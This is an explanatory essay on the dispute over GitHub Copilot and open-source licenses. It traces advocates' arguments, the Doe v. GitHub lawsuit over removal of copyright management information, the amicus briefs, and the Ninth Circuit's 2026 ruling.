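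Reda went further, arguing that Copilot's output can't be a derivative work because copyright covers only human creations, which leaves a machine's output in the public domain. If machine output were copyrightable, Reda argued, a music label could generate every possible tune and forbid others to use them. Meshed Insights' *AI Code Is Like Public Domain Code* (2022) made a similar claim in its title and called the reaction to Copilot a "moral panic".

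This part of the argument doesn't work, because whether a machine's output deserves a new copyright is a different question from whether it infringes an old one. A photocopied novel is still a copy, even though the photocopier isn't an author. Several readers made much the same objection under Reda's article, some citing the Quake routine. The point about short excerpts was much better and suited the Copilot of 2021, but it is a weaker defense of a tool that can write a whole program in which most of the code matches somebody else's project.

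One reader, a programmer who uses the name eevee, rejected the idea that critics wanted more copyright. She would have preferred machine learning to count as fair use, but she objected to GitHub taking code licensed to prevent proprietary exploitation and offering it for exactly that. She also thought the focus on verbatim copies was mistaken because someone could interleave the sentences of two novels and get a text that barely matched either but clearly derived from both. Another reader argued that copyleft's real target is secret source code, and that if there were no copyright to offer in exchange for it, companies could keep their code secret, as many online services already do.

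Kuhn agreed with Reda that copyright law is too harsh, and wrote that nearly all copyleft activists would like it rewritten. But he saw no prospect of that, because proprietary software and media companies have far more influence over legislation. He argued that if FOSS projects unilaterally give up copyleft claims, those companies will accept the concession and keep fully enforcing their own copyrights. They can also restrict users through contracts and patents, whereas free software has only copyleft.

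This is a good reason not to promise Microsoft anything without getting something in return, but a weaker reason to seek a broad court ruling. Reda worried about such a ruling because record labels and software companies could use it too. Reda made this argument well before going to work for GitHub on developer policy. Kuhn accepted that choosing copyright as a tool meant fighting in court, but he didn't say what would happen if the activists won too broad a ruling.

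In *Copilot, Copying, Commons, Community, Culture*, another of the Free Software Foundation's papers, the moral philosopher Seddon looked for a way to take the complaint seriously without relying on individual copyrights. He compared programmers to Indigenous peoples whose traditional art or knowledge of plants has been turned into commercial products. In both cases a community shares what it knows, and a company with more money and better technology sells it back. GitHub could answer that nobody has lost any code, because copying leaves the original in place. Seddon suspected that the real injury was a loss of relative power, since people who had meant to give something to everyone had enriched a company that was already strong. But he was wary of inventing a collective right to fix this because, unlike copyright, a community's right over its shared work might never expire.

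### Licenses that forbid AI training

Some developers would rather keep their code out of training altogether, and in February 2026 commenters on LWN argued over whether a free license can do that. NYKevin (2026), in *Is it free software?*, said that a blanket ban on training breaks two of the four freedoms that define free software, the freedom to study and change a program and the freedom to share modified versions. Such a ban would even stop someone from training a small model on one project and releasing its output under that project's own license. rgmoore thought any restriction on training would interfere with the freedom to study, and suggested asking whether the same act would infringe if a person did it. For example, a person wouldn't infringe by reading a lawfully obtained book but would by writing out a large part of it. draco replied that the comparison with people is limited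 because current models aren't trained in a way that lets them obey copyright law.

NYKevin left open whether a narrower ban could respect the four freedoms and still restrict today's models. Even then, it might not be enforceable. If training is fair use, a copyright license can't forbid it, so developers would have to make people accept a contract before seeing the code, which FOSS projects have usually avoided. A project also can't simply add a ban to GPL code that other people wrote, because the GPL doesn't allow further restrictions. Requiring AI companies to pass on authors' names would fit the free software tradition much better, since FOSS licenses have always been able to require credit. But if training is fair use, a license can't impose that condition on training either, so authors would have to rely on their rights in whatever the model copies.

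## Support for the lawsuit, opposition to it and the 2026 appeals ruling

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer, designer and programmer, wanted a court to enforce authors' rights in the code that Copilot copied. He first criticized the product in June 2022, the week GitHub began selling it. In *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*, he agreed with critics who considered Copilot "primarily an engine for violating open-source licenses". Like Kuhn, he objected that GitHub left users to check the licenses without giving them the information they needed.

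He did not object to AI coding tools in principle. He wanted one that kept license information attached to each piece of code, so that a user could ask for a function built only from MIT-licensed sources. He opposed licenses that forbid AI training, because restricting how people use code had never been part of open source. He also argued that the output might not be fair use even if the training was.

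At that point Butterick was not worried about open source itself, because he expected careful companies to ban Copilot rather than risk contaminating their own code. He conceded in early 2026 that they had not. But by October 2022 he had found another reason to worry. In a passage that Hayden Barnes quotes in Box of Cables' *The GitHub Copilot Lawsuit Threatens Open Source and Human Progress*, he described open source as a "collective intelligence" that newcomers constantly renew, and Copilot as an intruder. A programmer who looks for a library finds the project behind it, and may report a bug or eventually contribute. If Copilot supplies the same code, she may never learn that the project exists.

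This argument is better than it first appears because it doesn't depend on verbatim copying. A project can lose newcomers even if every line Copilot writes is original. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, an economic study Butterick later cited, concluded that AI coding raises productivity but weakens the contact with users that many maintainers rely on to earn their living. But copyright law does little to protect that contact, and a license notice under each suggestion would only partly restore it.

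### Why the programmers did not sue for infringement

Butterick and the Joseph Saveri Law Firm sued on behalf of two anonymous programmers on November 3, 2022. In *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot*, Butterick (2022) accused the companies of "unprecedented open-source software piracy". The suit covered 11 licenses that require attribution, including MIT, the GPL and Apache. A week later the lawyers filed a similar suit for two more programmers.

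The programmers relied mainly on section 1202(b), which bans removing copyright management information (CMI), and on the licenses as contracts. They did not sue for copyright infringement, which was unusual. Corbet (2022) pointed out in *Class action against GitHub Copilot*, on LWN, that breaking a FOSS license is normally a copyright matter.

The plaintiffs probably had practical reasons for not suing for infringement. An infringement suit would have faced GitHub's fair use defense and the registration requirement. It would also have been poorly suited to a class action, because the court might have had to decide, excerpt by excerpt, whether the original deserved protection and whether Copilot had copied it. Millions of authors could make the same complaint about missing notices, and because all 11 licenses require a notice, the contract claim could cover everyone too.

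An author who gives code away will struggle to prove a financial loss in a contract claim, and federal copyright law can override the claim if it merely repeats an infringement claim. Section 1202 avoids the problem of proving a loss by setting minimum damages of $2,500 per violation. Corbet quotes the plaintiffs' estimate of $9 billion, based on three violations for each of the 1.2 million Copilot users Microsoft had reported.

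That total assumes Copilot gave every user code with its notices removed. If GitHub's estimate of copying was right, most regular users probably did receive copied code within a few months, but some of it would have been too short or too obvious for copyright to protect. The programmers also asked for an order requiring Copilot to supply the missing notices.

### Doubts among people who shared the anger

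The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) was troubled by the money involved in the lawsuit. Its statement, *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022), appeared the day after the filing. The lawyers had consulted the SFC beforehand and said their clients wanted to move very quickly. The SFC shared the programmers' "frustration and anger" and thought there were many strong claims to pursue, but took no position on the claims in this case.

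The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) asked the plaintiffs to endorse the Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement, which it had drafted with the Free Software Foundation. Under one of these principles, enforcement must never put financial gain first. A company that breaks the GPL is supposed to start complying, which a payment alone does not achieve. The SFC warned that even a victory could be a loss for FOSS licensing if the remedies failed to correct GitHub's behavior. It also told readers that nearly all of them would probably belong to the class and would have to decide whether to take part. The SFC had not yet decided for itself. In a later post, it hoped the case would strengthen the precedent for copyleft "rather than primarily seeking financial compensation".

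The SFC's principle works best with a company that wants to cooperate. A $9 billion claim is harder for GitHub and Microsoft to ignore than the polite questions the SFC had asked them for a year without getting an answer.

Corbet was more pessimistic. Most class actions settle, often with a payment and no admission of wrongdoing. He thought a settlement might be the worst outcome for FOSS, because it would show other lawyers that there was money to be made while leaving the licensing questions open. More such suits could scare companies away from free software altogether. He also doubted one of the plaintiffs' main examples, a slow and buggy JavaScript function called isEven() that Copilot had reproduced from a textbook. The function checks whether a number is even, and he wasn't sure it contained enough creative expression for copyright to protect.

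The discussion under Corbet's article shows how hard it would have been to design a good remedy. The commenter apoelstra wondered whether Copilot could satisfy the licenses with one file, perhaps hundreds of megabytes long, naming every author in the training data. Every user would then have to ship a list that nobody would read. NYKevin pointed out that if the output derived from all the training code, it would have to satisfy several incompatible copyleft licenses at once, so nobody could distribute it. A useful court order would have had to make Copilot identify the source of each copy.

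### The case against a new right of attribution

Barnes thought FOSS advocates should support GitHub. His best argument is that free software depends on fair use. Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux, reimplements Microsoft's programming interfaces, and other projects reverse engineer proprietary software to build free alternatives. Developers also copy snippets from Stack Overflow without crediting anyone. Barnes argued that if courts read fair use more narrowly, FOSS projects would face lawsuits over minor license violations, and only large corporations could afford the lawyers needed to train a model.

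But the programmers had not pleaded infringement, so a win would not have narrowed fair use directly. Barnes described a more indirect danger, that a plaintiff who couldn't win an infringement case because the use was fair might sue over the missing notice instead. He also suggested that the programmers were preparing to bring software patents into the case, although patents are not among the claims Corbet lists.

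*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge* (2025), by Corynne McSherry and Victoria Noble, developed this objection. The two digital-rights groups argued that Congress had banned the removal of copyright management information (CMI) from existing works but had never created a general right to be credited. If leaving out a notice were enough to break the law, many lawful uses would become risky. In a 1992 case, the court ruled that the game company Accolade had made fair use of Sega's code by taking it apart to make compatible games, although this work had necessarily involved stripping out CMI. The brief gives similar examples involving image search, a music video and a high school choir.

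EFF admitted that most people who make fair use of a work would eventually win such a case, but feared that the high penalties would make them settle first. In a post about the brief, it warned of "copyright trolls", who make a business of threatening to sue. The brief also attacked the plaintiffs' strategy. Section 1202(b) applies only to removal without authority from the owner "or the law", and EFF argued that fair use is a form of legal authority. On this reading, the programmers had not avoided the question of fair use. EFF quoted a federal judge in a case against Meta, who thought Congress could hardly have wanted to excuse fair users from infringement and then punish them because "they removed some boilerplate".

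Saveri, Young, Butterick and colleagues (2025), in *Appellants' Reply Brief*, answered that their clients were not seeking a right of attribution. They agreed that someone who writes a vampire romance inspired by *Twilight* owes its author no credit under section 1202. But someone who receives the manuscript, deletes the title page and then reworks the story has removed copyright management information (CMI), however different the result. This distinction protects most ordinary borrowing, though it doesn't fully protect Accolade, which also started from a copy that contained CMI. The distinction also meant the programmers had to show that Copilot or its makers had removed CMI.

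The appeals court's list of friend-of-the-court briefs includes none from a FOSS licensing organization. The programmers' outside support came from the Authors Guild and trade associations for book, news and scientific publishers. Reda had warned in 2021 that programmers who demanded control over small excerpts were helping the press publishers' cause, and the publishers evidently saw a common interest. Authors Alliance (2025), which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, took a middle position. It thought section 1202(b) should cover exact copies and large excerpts, but not new adaptations.

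### Whether the copy has to be identical

According to Knowing Machines, Judge Tigar dismissed several claims in May 2023, including fraud, false designation of origin and interference with contracts. He let the programmers continue with their claims that the companies had removed copyright management information (CMI) and distributed copies without it. The companies then asked him to rule on an argument he had not yet addressed, that section 1202(b) applies only when someone removes CMI from an identical copy of a work.

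Tigar agreed with the defendants in early 2024. According to Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI Training Data Cases* (2024), the programmers had hurt their own case by acknowledging that Copilot more often produced a modified version than a verbatim copy. They amended their complaint, but Tigar found no identical copy among the new examples either, and on June 24 he dismissed the claim for good.

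A losing party normally must wait until a case ends to appeal. Sinatra (2024), in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, reports that on September 27 Tigar certified an early appeal, asking the Ninth Circuit whether liability is limited to removing CMI from an identical copy.

In their briefs, the companies no longer defended such a strict rule. GitHub and Microsoft wrote that there was no "freestanding, unbending requirement" of a literal match, and OpenAI agreed that a copy need not be identical. They now treated differences between the original and the copy as strong evidence that nobody had removed copyright information. The programmers' lawyers thought this was bad logic. If a thief tears the copyright page and the last chapter out of a book and sells the rest, the missing chapter doesn't prove that he left the copyright page in.

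The examples in the final complaint were better than isEven(). Copilot had reproduced the plaintiffs' own code with small differences, such as different line breaks, and one excerpt contained comments that Doe 1 had written. Comments are good evidence of copying, since two programmers are unlikely to explain their code in the same words, but they don't show how the copyright notice went missing. The plaintiffs also alleged that the companies had deliberately made Copilot vary its output to hide the copying. This allegation was much weaker, because a model that generates text from probabilities will often vary it anyway.

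Some lawyers still wanted a strict rule. Bersh (2026) proposed in the *Stanford Law Review* that language model companies should be liable only when the output exactly matches the training data, because the removal of copyright information is then clear and the company can prevent it. Companies could follow this rule, but it would not cover copied code with a few variable names changed.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

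Three judges heard the appeal on February 11, 2026. They asked both sides where to draw the line, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026). They issued their decision on September 16, in an opinion by Judge Miller.

The programmers won on standing, the rule that a plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a real injury or face a substantial risk of one. The companies had argued that the programmers manufactured their injury by prompting Copilot until it produced their own code. The court found that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. That finding could help other authors, who can rarely see what an AI tool produces for other users.

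The programmers lost on the output theory, the claim that Copilot removes CMI when it produces code. Miller relied on their own description of Copilot as a model that finds statistical patterns and predicts the most likely continuation. He concluded that such a tool does not remove CMI, because it creates new works that never contained it.

"New work" is an odd term for a nearly verbatim copy of somebody's code, comments included. Still, a person who types out a novel from memory and omits the novelist's name hasn't removed it from any existing copy. The novelist's obvious claim would be copyright infringement, which the programmers suing GitHub had chosen not to allege.

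The court asked whether the defendant removed or altered CMI from a copy of an existing protected work, and it did not require the copy to be identical. In the Computer & Communications Industry Association's *Doe v. Github* (2026), the association's John Lee acknowledged that similar works are not automatically immune and that similarity can be circumstantial evidence of removal. His trade group had supported the companies, so it had no reason to play down their victory. The programmers lost the appeal even though the court didn't adopt the rule Tigar had used to dismiss their claim.

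The court held that the programmers had forfeited the input theory, which concerns the removal of CMI while a company prepares code for training, and refused to consider it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that they had not given enough notice that they wished to pursue it. Their lawyers had insisted that the theory was in the complaint, citing an allegation that the companies stripped CMI from code after its authors uploaded it and before Copilot's users received it. They also noted that early versions of Copilot sometimes produced copyright notices and that later ones stopped, which Saveri and colleagues thought removal before training could plausibly explain. A filter on the output would explain the change equally well, and the early notices suggest that at least some CMI was still in the training data at first.

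Because of the forfeiture, the court never decided whether stripping notices from training data is lawful, although Lee's headline credited it with saving AI training. It didn't rule on fair use either. Another plaintiff could still bring the input theory, preferably with evidence of how a company processed its data, but EFF's fair use argument would remain an obstacle. AI companies began citing the decision immediately. The next day, Anthropic pointed it out to the judge in a suit over song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

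The appeal did not cover the original complaint's two contract claims, one under the open-source licenses and the other under GitHub's terms of service and privacy policy. The license claim is closer to what FOSS developers had complained about since 2021, because leaving out a required notice can breach a license even if nobody removed an existing notice. The programmers would still have to show that the licenses bound the companies and covered Copilot's output. They also could not seek the $2,500 minimum, which applies only to CMI violations. With much less money at stake, an order to comply with the licenses would matter more, and the SFC had wanted the suit to focus on compliance.
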